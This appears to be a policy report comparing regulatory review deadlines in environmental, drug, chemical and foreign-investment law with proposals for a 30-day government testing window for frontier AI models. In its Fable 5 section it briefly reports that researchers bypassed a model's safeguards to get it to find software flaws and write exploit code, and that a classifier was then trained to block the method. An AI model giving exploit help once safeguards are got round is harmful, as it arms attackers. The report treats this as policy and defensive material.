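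A sponsor can now also prepare the document itself under the agency's supervision, but the agency must still evaluate the work independently and take responsibility for it. An AI law could similarly let a developer run some of the tests and have CAISI check them, which would save time if checking took less work than testing. CAISI would need enough access to repeat any test it doubted.

### Review times before and after 2023

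The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, has the broadest data on review times. CEQ's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 final statements. It measures the time from the notice of intent to the final statement and groups the statements by the year in which agencies finished them:

| Year finished | Median time | Finished within two years |
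|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

Reviews became faster, but most of the improvement came before Congress acted in 2023. The median review time fell by more than a year between 2019 and 2021. Regulations issued in July 2020 had already set targets of one year for assessments and two for statements, according to the *NEPA EIS Dashboard*, a website that tracks the reviews. Funding may also help explain the improvement. The White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025) cites $1 billion for review staff and technology in those years.

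CEQ said in January 2025 that it did not yet have data to show the effect of the two-year deadline, which was less than two years old. Many statements finished in 2024 had begun before the law changed. CEQ suggested survival analysis, a statistical method that would follow reviews from their start and include unfinished ones.

A simple before-and-after comparison can badly overstate the effect of deadlines. *Deadlines Alone Won't Fix Permitting*, an article from the infrastructure think tank Aii, describes an analysis of CEQ's 1,903 records. Statements took an average of 49 months before the law and 13.5 months after it. Once the analysts controlled for the agency and the year a project started, the reduction was 11% and not statistically significant.

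The end date of the data probably explains much of the raw gap. A statement begun after the law took effect on June 3, 2023 had to be finished within 19 months to appear in records that stop in December 2024. Slower statements were still unfinished, so they were left out of the average. An early report on AI testing that counted only completed tests would have the same bias, because the models with worrying results would still be in testing.

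The page limits may have had a modest effect. Zapatka and Landau compared energy-related documents and found that the median impact statement fell from 260 pages to 212 after the law, while assessments stayed about the same length. About 35% of the later statements still exceeded 300 pages, the limit for the most complex projects. The comparison doesn't show that the limits caused the drop, and it leaves out appendices, so some text may have moved there.

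### Explanations for late reviews

Every year, agencies must tell Congress which NEPA deadlines they missed and why. CEQ (2025) collected the first two years of these reports, to June 3, 2025, and counted 153 late assessments and two late impact statements. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for work in waterways and wetlands, accounted for 85 of the assessments.

These figures do not give a failure rate, because CEQ did not report how many documents were due. Agencies sent the information voluntarily, and those with nothing late did not have to reply. The Interior Department, which leads many reviews of energy projects, does not appear in the count. It may have met every deadline, or it may not have reported.

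The low number of late impact statements means even less, because a statement begun on the day the law took effect would not have been due until June 3, 2025, when the count ended. The two late statements on the list were begun before the law took effect. One was a review of sunscreen ingredients from 2021, and the other was a review of a South Carolina power line that started in January 2005.

Some of the reasons given are much more useful than others. CEQ's list includes five housing projects whose applicants took 6 to 8.5 months to submit their final applications. The housing department had worked on each review for no more than seven months, but the time it spent waiting counted toward the one-year limit. The Army Corps used the same sentence for more than a dozen other projects, saying that its delay "potentially included such factors as large workload" and further review by staff.

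Another late assessment was for a cyber operations building at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. The NSA and two military cyber commands had signed the finding by December 2024, a month before the deadline. The garrison commander's signature, the only one remaining, was held up in the base's legal office, and the review finished in May. A deadline on AI testing would need to cover signing the report as well as running the tests.

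Some agencies also changed a deadline after missing it. The Army Corps had until July 2, 2024 to finish its review of a Louisiana housing development. In October it extended the deadline to December 31, and it offered the permit in February 2025. In another Louisiana case, a hydrogen project missed its deadline in November 2024, was resubmitted the following April and received a new deadline a year later.

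### Work before the clock and lawsuits afterwards

Official reviews could get shorter because more of the work happens before the clock starts. Companies planning European mergers often spend months in talks with the European Commission before they formally notify it, and a NEPA agency might ask a sponsor for more studies before issuing its notice of intent. The 2023 law makes this somewhat harder by starting the clock on the earliest of three dates, but all three depend on the agency's actions.

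CEQ's figures cannot show whether such a shift occurred, because they begin with the notice. ACORE's average for FAST-41 projects also excludes work before the application. To detect a shift, researchers would need the date each sponsor first approached the agency, recorded the same way before and after the deadline took effect.

CEQ's measure also leaves out the time between the final statement and the formal decision, which had a median of 2.8 months. The two-year limit covers only the statement, so an agency can meet it and still keep the sponsor waiting for a decision. A law that gave CAISI 30 days to finish testing but set no deadline for the licensing decision would allow the same delay.

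FAST-41 did change the rules for lawsuits. Opponents of a covered project must sue within two years of the notice that an agency has authorised it, or sooner if another federal law sets a shorter limit. To challenge the NEPA review, they must also have commented during it, according to the U.S. Code's *Litigation, judicial review, and savings provision*. The commenting requirement gives critics a reason to raise problems while the agency can still fix them.

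It is unknown whether deadlines have led to more or fewer lawsuits. The litigation surveys on CEQ's list of publications stop at 2013. In December 2025 the House passed a bill that would require CEQ to report each year on lawsuits, costs and review times, but the Senate had not voted on it by April 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Studying NEPA's Impact on Projects Act*. A 2025 Supreme Court ruling that narrowed NEPA will complicate later comparisons because it could reduce successful challenges regardless of the deadlines' effect.

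### Paying for speed, emergency reviews and pending bills

Since July 2025, project sponsors have been able to pay for a faster NEPA review. The fee is 125% of the cost of the review, and it shortens the deadline to one year for an environmental impact statement and 180 days for an environmental assessment. If a statement cost the agency $2 million, the sponsor would pay $2.5 million to cut the deadline from two years to one. A similar fee would speed up AI testing only if CAISI could quickly use the money to hire qualified testers or buy computing power.

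The Interior Department went much further in April 2025, announcing emergency procedures for certain energy and mining projects. It aimed to finish environmental assessments in about 14 days and impact statements in about 28. The median impact statement completed in 2024 had taken 26 months. An agency could save that much time by relying on existing studies, assigning many more people or examining less, and no one could tell which from the finishing date alone.

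Congress was still considering broader changes in mid-2026. The SPEED Act, from Representatives Bruce Westerman and Jared Golden, would add deadlines for agencies and limit the scope and timing of court challenges. Tiber Creek Group's *Energy Spotlight Permitting Certainty* (2026), a lobbying firm's summary from June, lists it alongside bills to stop agencies from revoking permits already issued. Those bills address a risk that deadlines do not, since a later administration may still revoke a permit that was issued on time. Like the AI bills, any of these bills not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse.

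### When the dispute is about two weeks

FAST-41's procedure would not work for a 30-day AI review if Congress copied it unchanged, because the timetable might not be set until day 74. The timetable would have to be agreed before the developer delivered the model. For Heron, it might have required a working copy on day 1, the first biology results by day 15 and all results by day 30. If the first results were late or worrying, the developer would learn halfway through the review that the release date was in doubt.

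The limit on extensions would scale down better. Extending the 30-day window by half would have given CAISI until day 45, one day after Heron's specialists finished. An official outside the testing team could approve the extension, as the Permitting Council's director does for long delays, but would need the security clearance to see the results and would have to answer within a day or two. The ban on changing a date in the 30 days before it would have to shrink to perhaps five days.

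Publishing the timetable is riskier for an AI model than for a mine. If a public website showed that Heron's biology tests had overrun, malicious users might guess that the model was worth trying. CAISI could give the full timetable to the developer and to congressional committees, and publish only how many reviews had run late and by how long. Those figures would come too late to speed up Heron's review, but they could help CAISI argue for more staff. The law should also require specific reasons for each delay, since the Army Corps satisfied a similar duty by repeating one vague sentence.

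A court-ordered schedule would usually arrive too late. If Heron's developer went to court on day 31 and the judge ruled in three weeks, the order would come on day 52, eight days after the specialists had finished. If they had still been working, a NEPA-style order could have given them until day 142. If Congress required a ruling within a week, the judge would have to decide by day 38, probably from classified test results, whether to refuse the specialists the six more days they needed, and few judges would refuse.

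The right to petition would be more useful if a review had stopped altogether. If Heron's review had been pending for five months and nobody was testing the model, a judge could see the problem without any expertise in biology. An order to finish within three weeks could then end the delay without releasing an untested model. The developer might still hesitate to sue, because it would probably need the same testers for its next model within months.

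## Drug and chemical laws that gave up automatic permission

Congress has twice removed automatic permission from a safety law. From 1938 to 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did nothing for 60 days. From 1976 to 2016, a company could manufacture a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did nothing for 90 days. Both agencies must now make an explicit decision, but a company can still start testing a drug on people if the FDA does nothing for 30 days.

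### Sixty days for a new drug

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company could not sell a new drug until its application took effect. The company had to submit its safety studies but did not have to show that the drug worked. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials postponed that date in writing, to no later than day 180. To refuse an application, officials had to offer the company a hearing and issue their order before the application took effect. They could refuse if they had too little information to judge whether the drug was safe.

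Frances Kelsey, who joined the FDA as a medical reviewer in August 1960, later gave the agency a long account of how this worked. Reviewers got a reminder on day 59 of every application, because the agency feared that someone "asleep at the switch" would let a drug through. She understood that a drug had gotten through this way once. Only about a dozen medical officers reviewed new drugs, and some of them worked half-time.

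### Kelsey and thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sleeping pill sold in West Germany from 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. Its American distributor, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to the FDA on September 12, 1960. According to Warsh (2018), glowing reports from Europe made the application look routine, so the agency gave it to Kelsey, its newest medical officer.

Kelsey worked with a chemist and a pharmacologist from other departments, and they judged the application "incomplete in many respects", according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and found mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, questioned how well the body absorbed the drug, since animals might tolerate large doses only because they absorbed so little. Kelsey thought many of the roughly 30 doctors' reports were closer to testimonials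 than to scientific studies.

On November 10, 59 days after Merrell applied, Kelsey sent the company a letter listing gaps in its application. The letter restarted the 60-day review period without refusing the application. A speaker in Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* calls this method a loophole. Merrell sent more material, and the reviewers found more gaps.

In early 1961 Kelsey read in the *British Medical Journal* that some patients who took thalidomide for long periods had developed painful nerve damage in their arms and feet. She reasoned that if a few months of the drug could do this to an adult, up to nine months might harm a fetus. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and would not run another study, though it offered to put a warning on the label. The company was losing patience, because it had hoped to sell thalidomide for Christmas 1960 and a second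 Christmas was approaching.

On November 30, 1961, Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. By then, Merrell's application had been pending for 444 days. Merrell formally withdrew the application the following March.

The power to call an application incomplete made a large difference, because an ordinary postponement would have run out on March 11, 1961, more than eight months before the news from Germany. By that date, the FDA would have had to refuse the application or let the drug go on sale. It might well have won a hearing over a refusal, since missing information was a lawful ground, but it would have had to defend a new reviewer's doubts about a popular product.

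The same method could have kept a harmless drug off the market indefinitely. In Kelsey's account, the main safeguard was reviewers' professional standards. They had to list specific faults, and she thought it unsporting to set an application aside and then call it incomplete at the last minute.

The delay also helped because Europeans were taking the drug in the meantime, and evidence of the birth defects emerged there rather than from the FDA's own tests. If a government held back a frontier model for 14 months, it would learn nothing comparable unless it tested the model during that time or a similar model came out elsewhere.

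### More than 1,000 doctors already had the drug

Merrell had meanwhile sent thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors. The 1938 law let experts investigate a drug before its application took effect, and Merrell used this partly to publicise a product it expected to sell soon. Its representatives told doctors that approval was close. The FDA thought only the 30 or 40 investigators it knew about had the drug, and it did not get the full list until April 1962.

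Officials eventually linked ten American cases of phocomelia, a severe malformation of the limbs, to these supplies, and at least seven more to thalidomide from abroad. Kelsey did not claim that the count was complete.

A rule that covered only the public release of an AI model would leave a similar gap. Under President Trump's order, trusted partners receive a model before the public does, and a developer's own staff may use it even earlier.

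### The 1962 amendments

U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) required companies to get approval before selling a drug. Officials had 180 days, or longer if the company agreed, to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. If they did neither, the company still could not sell the drug. FDA's *1962 Drug Amendments* describes this as a change from applications taking effect automatically to requiring "an affirmative decision".

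Companies now also had to provide substantial evidence that a drug worked. This improved the applications but gave reviewers far more to read. Kelsey recalled that the thalidomide application filled about four volumes, each the size of a city phone book, while later ones filled 150 to 200. Congress has since given the FDA other review deadlines, and separate research has studied their effects on drug safety.

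The amendments also strengthened the government's powers after approval. Officials could suspend an approval immediately if a drug posed an imminent hazard. They could also withdraw an approval after a hearing if new evidence cast doubt on the drug's safety, and Heron's agency would have needed both powers on day 44.

Thalidomide is weaker evidence against the 60-day rule than it may seem, because the drug never reached the American market through automatic approval. But it stayed off the market only because reviewers kept finding faults in the application, and a better-prepared application might have satisfied them before anyone knew about the birth defects. A House committee was already considering stronger drug laws when the heart specialist Helen Taussig described the European cases to it.

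### Why silence still allows clinical trials

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first submit its plans and safety data to the FDA. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011) allows the trial to begin 30 days after the FDA receives them, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold", an order not to start. The FDA can allow an earlier start. The 1962 amendments let officials regulate trials but set no waiting period. The FDA set the 30-day rule by regulation, and Congress added it to the statute in 1997.

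FDA's *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1983) helps explain why the agency kept its early review short. Only 20% of the new compounds that companies tested on people reached a marketing application, so a full review before the first trial would mostly have covered drugs that were never sold. The FDA also reported that research could proceed within 30 days in 90% of cases.

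The agency therefore narrowed its grounds for stopping first trials. Under FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987), it could stop one only if the trial posed an "unreasonable and significant risk" to participants. In later, larger trials, it could also object to a design too poor to produce useful evidence. The company had to telephone the agency within three working days of learning of an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction, and report other serious, unexpected reactions within ten working days.

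Drug trials involve fewer people than general sale, the participants normally consent, and the FDA can stop a trial after it has begun. A mistake in the initial 30-day review can therefore do less damage than a mistaken marketing approval, though it can still kill someone.

Companies could start quickly by default, but the FDA made holds easy to impose. One commenter on the proposed rules asked for 48 hours' notice of a hold on safety grounds and a right to speak to the official first. The FDA declined to guarantee either, because the short review period left its officials so little time. It promised a brief explanation when it imposed a hold and a full written one within 30 days.

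Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would be much harder to impose. If Congress kept them that way but allowed AI models to be released after 30 days without a government response, it would copy the drug rule's default without the more easily used power to intervene that makes that default tolerable.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company needs the FDA's written authorisation to begin a trial that has an exception from informed consent, such as one on unconscious emergency patients. The FDA still has 30 days to answer, but if it misses that deadline, the trial cannot begin by default as some other trials can.

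An AI law could make a similar distinction. After 30 days of silence from the regulator, Heron's developer could offer the model to 200 vetted users on its own computers, but it would need an express decision before general release. But if one of those users attacked someone with a biological weapon, the victim would never have agreed to the risk. The exception for trials without consent suggests that even limited access should need an express decision if the unfinished tests concern harm to outsiders. Publishing the model's weights would not count as limited access.

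In the 1980s the FDA considered letting companies use private boards, instead of the agency, to review first trials. Opponents feared that companies would "shop around" for lenient boards, and that supervising the boards would cost the agency more than it saved. A law that accepted tests by private AI assessors would need to address both objections.

### Ninety days for a new chemical

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days for good cause. If it took no action in that time, the company could start. Officials might have taken no action because they had studied the chemical and seen no problem, or because they had too little information to justify restricting it.

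The Lautenberg Act of 2016 kept the 90-day review period but barred manufacture until the EPA had made a finding on the chemical's risk. If the EPA is late, it must refund the company's fee and still finish the review, but the company has to wait for the finding before making or selling the chemical.

| Type of application | Time limit | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New drug, 1938–1962 | 60 days; officials could postpone to day 180 | Company may sell the drug |
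| New drug, under the 1962 amendments | 180 days, or longer by agreement | Company must wait |
| Ordinary clinical trial | 30 days | Trial may begin |
| Trial with an exception from informed consent | 30 days | Company must wait |
| New chemical, 1976–2016 | 90 days; EPA could extend to 180 | Company may manufacture |
| New chemical, since 2016 | 90 days; EPA can extend to 180 | Company must wait; EPA refunds the fee |

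### Late chemical reviews since 2016

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in February 2023 that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time in reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the EPA completed 1,163 reviews in that period, and GAO found that they took 181 days or more between 53% and 90% of the time. Many reviews therefore ran longer than the longest extension the EPA could give itself, though not all of these broke the law, because a company can agree to pause the review period.

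GAO's figures exclude unfinished reviews, so they do not measure the backlog. The complaints have continued since. Bloomberg Law's *EPA, Industry Seek Ways to Speed Chemicals Reviews, Regulations* (February 2026) reported that the EPA and manufacturers were looking for faster methods. Douglas Troutman, the EPA official responsible for chemical safety, said getting reviews back on track was extremely important.

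Under the old law, a chemical could leave the queue on day 90 whether or not anyone had finished studying it, so a large backlog could hardly build up. The new law kept the chemical off the market until the review was done, which made unfinished reviews visible. The delays after 2016 therefore do not prove that EPA staff became slower.

The EPA was also late in reviewing existing chemicals, which normally stay on sale during the review. GAO found that for the first ten existing chemicals under the amended law, the EPA finished the initial planning step on time but missed all but one of the later deadlines. The agency was late both when delay held up companies' sales and when it held up protection for the public, which suggests that changing the default rule alone would not have made it punctual.

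EPA officials mainly blame a lack of money. Michal Freedhoff, then in charge of chemical safety, wrote in December 2024 that even "robust strategic plans" would be useless without the resources to carry them out, according to Manufacturing Dive. The agency said the 2016 law had dramatically increased its workload, and it asked for $131.9 million and about 452 staff to carry out the whole Act in fiscal 2025.

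GAO put more of the blame on management. It faulted the lack of a standardised review process, as manufacturers had (Borst, 2025, *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*). The EPA's inspector general found other problems, including frequent faults in the computer systems that hold companies' confidential information. The corrections were still pending in November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EPA's FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements*.

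Some of the trouble is older than the 2016 law. The EPA's handling of toxic chemicals has been on GAO's list of high-risk government programmes since 2009. The new duty probably made this weakness much worse for companies, because an overloaded office could no longer let a chemical through by doing nothing.

### Safer chemicals or slower ones?

Manufacturers told GAO that delays had kept them out of markets and damaged their relations with customers. GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* points out that slow reviews could also give existing chemicals an advantage over new, possibly safer ones. This could work against the purpose of the law.

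The same could happen with AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused far more jailbreak requests than the model before it, so delaying Astra would have left users with weaker safeguards for longer. But Astra was also better at hacking, so a delay would have had some benefit. Reviewers would have to compare the new model with those already in use instead of assuming that delay is safe.

Supporters of the 2016 law can argue that a late decision is better than an unexamined chemical, which is reasonable when exposure could be wide and hard to reverse. Still, the figures on late reviews do not measure how much harm the law has prevented. That would be hard to estimate because illness from a chemical may take decades to appear and have several possible causes.

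An express finding does not guarantee a careful review either. Environmental groups accused the first Trump administration of pushing EPA staff to approve chemicals so quickly that they were rubber-stamping them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*, the EPA official Lynn Dekleva later praised staff for completing more than 50 risk assessments a month. They had sped up partly by changing how they evaluated chemicals made in low volumes. Dekleva, who had worked for DuPont and the industry's main trade association, said the analyses protected human health.

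An outsider cannot tell from the speed alone whether the EPA had removed wasted effort or useful checks, but opponents can challenge its findings in court. In August 2026, two environmental groups asked a federal appeals court to review the EPA's approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). The judges can examine the EPA's reasons, whereas the judges in *Sprint Nextel* had no decision by the telecoms regulator to review.

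### Missing evidence and unfinished tests

Drug companies run the studies that the FDA reviews, so Kelsey could fairly call Merrell's application incomplete. CAISI would run many of the tests itself. If Heron's developer had delivered a working model and every document on day 1, the evidence missing on day 30 would be results from tests that CAISI had not finished, and CAISI could not fairly call the developer's submission incomplete.

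Congress could instead require the developer to submit results from its own biology tests, as drug companies submit trial results. The agency could then refuse a licence if those tests were inadequate. CAISI would still need time to repeat the important ones, because a developer seeking release has a reason to prefer tests the model will pass. Merrell's testimonials, for example, came from doctors the company had chosen.

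Delay also affects industrial chemicals and frontier models differently. A useful chemical may sell for decades, so a six-month delay may take up only a small part of its commercial life. A review of 181 days, common at the EPA, could use up most or all of a closed frontier model's lead over open-weight models in cyber skills.

An AI law that required an express decision would need enough testers from the day it took effect. The 2016 chemicals law required express decisions immediately, and the EPA fell behind. OpenAI's blueprint would delay mandatory CAISI evaluations until CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. That would avoid an early backlog, but if Congress never provided the money, the requirement might never take effect.

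## When the clock starts, pauses and restarts

A 30-day limit can delay a model for months or leave testers with only a week, depending on when the clock starts, what pauses it and what restarts it. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide under review for over a year by calling the application incomplete, and merging companies refile to give officials a second 30 days. Similar moves have a long history under two other American laws, on water pollution and foreign investment. In the summer of 2026, the US government held back models from OpenAI and Anthropic with no published time limit.

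### A state's year to object

Section 401 of the Clean Water Act gives states a veto over some federal projects. A company that wants a federal licence for a dam, for example, must ask the state to certify that the dam will meet water quality standards. The state loses its veto if it "fails or refuses to act" within a reasonable time, and at most a year after receiving the request, according to the clause quoted in *FERC v. States* (2024), a law journal article. The project still faces federal review, because the company still needs the licence.

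The word "receiving" matters because, if the clock started only when a request was complete, a state could keep asking for information and never reach its deadline. New York refused to certify a gas pipeline in August 2017, 21 months after the company's request arrived, and argued that its one-year limit had started only when the request was complete. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that the year ran from receipt.

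California and Oregon avoided the deadline by agreement. PacifiCorp, a power company, needed a new licence for its dams on the Klamath River and had signed a settlement meant to lead to the removal of several of them. According to FERC (2020), the settlement required the company to withdraw and resubmit its requests every year so that the states would not lose their authority. JD Supra describes an annual letter that withdrew the request and resubmitted the same one. This went on for about a decade.

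The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had not agreed to any of this and went to court while the dams were still running on the terms of an expired licence. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC*, Judge Sentelle (2019) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the law requires a waiver once a request has been pending for more than a year. According to Justia's summary, *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), the resubmissions had not started new review periods, so both states had lost their authority to review the requests.

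A similar arrangement could suit both sides in AI testing if selected customers were already using the model. The developer would have some income and the testers would have more time, so neither would be in a hurry to finish. The people exposed to the model's risks would have no part in the agreement.

The ruling is narrow because PacifiCorp had resubmitted an identical request, so the court did not have to decide "how different a request must be" to count as new, as JD Supra points out. That question would arise under an AI law whenever a developer altered a model during testing. The D.C. Circuit (2025) described its rule as covering agreements made "solely with the intention of delaying certification", an intention that is hard to prove. The law firm Troutman reported in a note on later cases that no court had yet found enough evidence of such a scheme.

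States can also stop the clock by denying a request. California twice denied requests from two irrigation districts just before the year ended, but let them apply again. In *Turlock Irrigation District v. FERC* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that these denials counted as acting in time. A denial gives the applicant reasons and a decision to challenge, but each new application gives the state another year.

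An agency with a veto over Heron, the imaginary model, could use the same method on day 29 by denying the licence for lack of biology results and inviting the developer to reapply. The new window would run to about day 59. A law could prevent this by allowing such a denial only when the developer had failed to supply something. That rule would block the denial here because the agency was responsible for the missing results.

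### Ninety days for foreign investment, and often more

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, screens foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security. It has 45 days to review a deal once it accepts the companies' notice, and 45 more to investigate if it still has concerns. In extraordinary circumstances it can add 15 days. If it refers the deal to the president, the president has 15 days to decide, for a maximum of 120 days in all.

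Companies can go beyond that limit if the committee lets them withdraw their notice and refile it. They usually do this because they are still negotiating conditions that would let the deal go ahead, but a buyer facing a likely refusal also has little to lose by starting again. In 2023 companies filed 233 full notices, of which 128 went to the second stage. They withdrew 57 notices and refiled 43 of those.

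Refiling can also suit the government. Nippon Steel refiled its notice for the purchase of U.S. Steel in September 2024, which moved the decision past that November's presidential election. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it, with conditions, in June. A decision on a frontier model could be just as awkward for a government before an election, and the government could delay it without recording a refusal by asking the developer to refile.

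CFIUS has two other rules that an AI law might borrow. It can reject a notice during the review if the deal changes materially, or if the companies take more than three business days to answer a question without getting an extension. Its deadlines also stop when government funding lapses. If AI testing had used the funding rule, the shutdown of late 2025 could have added up to 43 days to a review, which is longer than an entire 30-day window. Congress could avoid this by keeping the testers at work during a shutdown.

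### GPT-5.6: thirteen days at the government's request

OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, 2026, and had already shown officials the models' capabilities and its launch plans. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company began with a small group of partners instead, at the officials' request. Around 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved them one by one.

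CAISI tested the models during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the models publicly on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

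Neither side cited a law that required the delay. OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but two weeks earlier the government had forced Anthropic's newest models offline. The Center for American Progress (2026) argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this threat made the scheme voluntary "in name only". The think tank is critical of the administration and cannot show what OpenAI would have done without the Anthropic case. Still, a company that had just seen a competitor lose its main product would have found the request hard to refuse.

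No one can say which day of a review July 9 was, because the framework for President Trump's order was unfinished and no rule settled how to count. The order counts its 30 days back from release to trusted partners. If the preview was that release, the period ended on June 26, and CAISI's testing during the preview fell outside the period. If only the public launch counted, July 9 was at least day 13, or a later day if the count began when OpenAI first briefed officials. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) concludes that the start of the clock, the grounds for extending it and the effect of its expiry were all undefined.

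### Fable 5: nineteen days under an export control

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, American officials, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards.

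At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

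The legal basis was export control, which restricts the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the Amazon method in over 99%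 of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He did not define the word there. De Mooy notes that customers had seen no published criteria for the shutdown and no defined path for ending it.

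A deadline on pre-release testing would not have shortened this shutdown, because the order came after release and under a different power. If a statute let Heron's developer release the model on day 31, the Commerce Department could still stop it on day 34 unless the statute also limited export controls. Congress might well want to keep such a power for cases where new evidence emerges. It could require officials who use the power to state their evidence and set an end date, as the FRONTIER Act would for its emergency orders.

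Companies disliked the uncertainty as much as the delay. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said there was a "real need for a formal process", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided a statute makes the process transparent, fair and clear.

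The secret framework from August may have settled some of this. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models, not open-weight ones. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement.

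### What a complete submission contains

Officials encouraged companies in August to submit models as close as possible to public release, according to Axios. That makes the results more relevant to what users will get but leaves less time to fix anything the testers find. Early access to unfinished versions would help, as long as it didn't start the review clock.

The Fable case shows why a submission needs more than the model's weights. Fable and Mythos had the same underlying model but different safeguards, and the government's concern was about a way around the safeguards. A complete submission would probably need five things:

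| Item | What the developer delivers | Why the testers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Final model | The version it intends to release, as weights or through secure access | Results may not hold for a different version |
| Launch safeguards | The refusals, classifiers and account checks that users will face | To measure how hard the product is to misuse |
| Version with safeguards removed | The same model without those protections, or with as few as possible | To measure what it could do if they failed |
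| Documents | The developer's own test results, known weaknesses and release plan | To choose tests and avoid repeating work |
| Working access | A successful trial run, enough computing capacity and a technical contact | To start testing on day 1 |

The release plan matters because open weights let users remove safeguards. If a developer switched from hosted access to open weights on day 25, the tests of its launch safeguards would be nearly worthless, so the clock should restart even if the model had not changed.

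Someone must also decide whether a submission is complete. Giving CAISI unlimited time to do so would lead to the same argument as New York's pipeline did. The FCC's rule for small antennas is a better model because it requires officials to identify gaps promptly. CAISI could have three working days to list everything missing, after which the submission would count as complete. Only the paperwork would be deemed approved, and CAISI could still ask questions later.

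### Safety fixes during the test

Testing should lead to fixes, so the law should not punish a developer for making one. If adding a classifier restarted the 30-day review window, a developer that found a weakness on day 28 might keep quiet and fix it after release. An agency short of time could ask for a trivial fix to get another month. But if fixes never added any time, a developer could replace all its safeguards on day 29 and release a system that nobody had tested.

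How a change affects the deadline depends on what has changed. A new classifier around Heron would not alter what the model could do without it, so testers could continue the biology tests on the version without safeguards and would only need to repeat their attacks on the safeguards. Congress could give them at least seven days after delivery to do this. A classifier delivered on day 20 would leave the deadline at day 30, while one delivered on day 28 would move it to day 35.

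Retraining the model itself can change abilities that the testers have already measured, so a full restart of the clock would be fair unless CAISI agreed that a shorter check was enough. The developer could ask CAISI which would apply before retraining, so that it knew how much time the fix would add.

### When access fails

Suppose Heron's testers lose four days because the developer's servers are down, and three more because the agency's secure computers break. The clock should pause for the first four days but keep running for the other three. Otherwise, each side would benefit from its own failures. Automatic records of when the model was reachable would settle most disputes about how many days were lost.

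It is not always clear who is at fault for a failure. The model may work on the developer's computers but crash on the government's, and each side may blame the other's software. A trial run before day 1 would catch many such problems. For the rest, the law could split the lost time equally between the two sides, which would be crude but quicker than an investigation.

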